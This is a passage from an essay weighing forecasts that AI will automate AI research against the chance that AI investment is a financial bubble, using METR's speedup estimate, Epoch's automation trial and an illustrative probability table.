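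Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best researchers without AI. In August, even the one who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

A developer would get METR's estimated speedup of 1.7 times, by Amdahl's law, if AI did about 42% of the work a hundred times faster and none of the rest. The estimate is therefore consistent with AI being about to take over the whole job, but also with AI having taken over the easier part and struggling with what remains. The most important evidence for telling which is true is how fast the remaining human share is shrinking.

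The gap between what AI can do and what research requires does seem to be shrinking. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on their organisation's real work, including planning research projects, and the best models scored 65%. AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller trial, although the two results aren't directly comparable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these abilities are also getting harder to measure, so outsiders may find it difficult to follow further progress.

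### A bubble and self-improvement at the same time

Whether investors lose money and whether AI automates AI research are separate questions, so all four combinations are possible. For illustration, the table combines the 27% estimate with a hypothetical 40% chance that investors lose money if self-improvement is near and a 60% chance if it isn't.

| | Investors get their money back | Investors lose money |
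|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement is near | 16%: developers keep enough of the gains to pay their rents and debts | 11%: customers, rivals or later buyers get most of the gains |
| Self-improvement isn't near | 29%: ordinary sales cover the cost | 44%: companies have built more than customers will pay for |

Competition could put investors in the top-right cell. Suppose automated research lets one developer do ten times as much work with each chip. If nobody else has the method, the developer can charge slightly less than its rivals and keep most of the savings. But if three rivals find similar methods within a few months, competition may cut the price of each task by 90%.

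Self-improvement through better software would be like a sudden, enormous increase in the supply of computers, which would be bad for companies that had just borrowed money to buy them. If each chip could do ten times as much work, falling prices could hurt the owners unless customers bought ten times as much. If customers bought only five times as much, half the chips would sit idle.

Investors can also be right about AI and still lose money by investing too early. If a data center's tenant runs out of money in 2029 and AI automates research in 2030, the original investors may already have lost their money, like those in the bankrupt railway. Aschenbrenner's fund had a similar problem in July 2026, when its banks demanded their money before his forecast for 2027 could be tested.

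Faster research and falling share prices have already coincided. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and Nvidia's shares fell 14% ten days later.

A crash could delay self-improvement by cutting off the money for experiments, but it wouldn't be strong evidence that the technology had failed. With the numbers in the table, learning that investors had lost their money would lower the estimated chance that self-improvement is near from 27% to 20%, the estimate before considering the spending.
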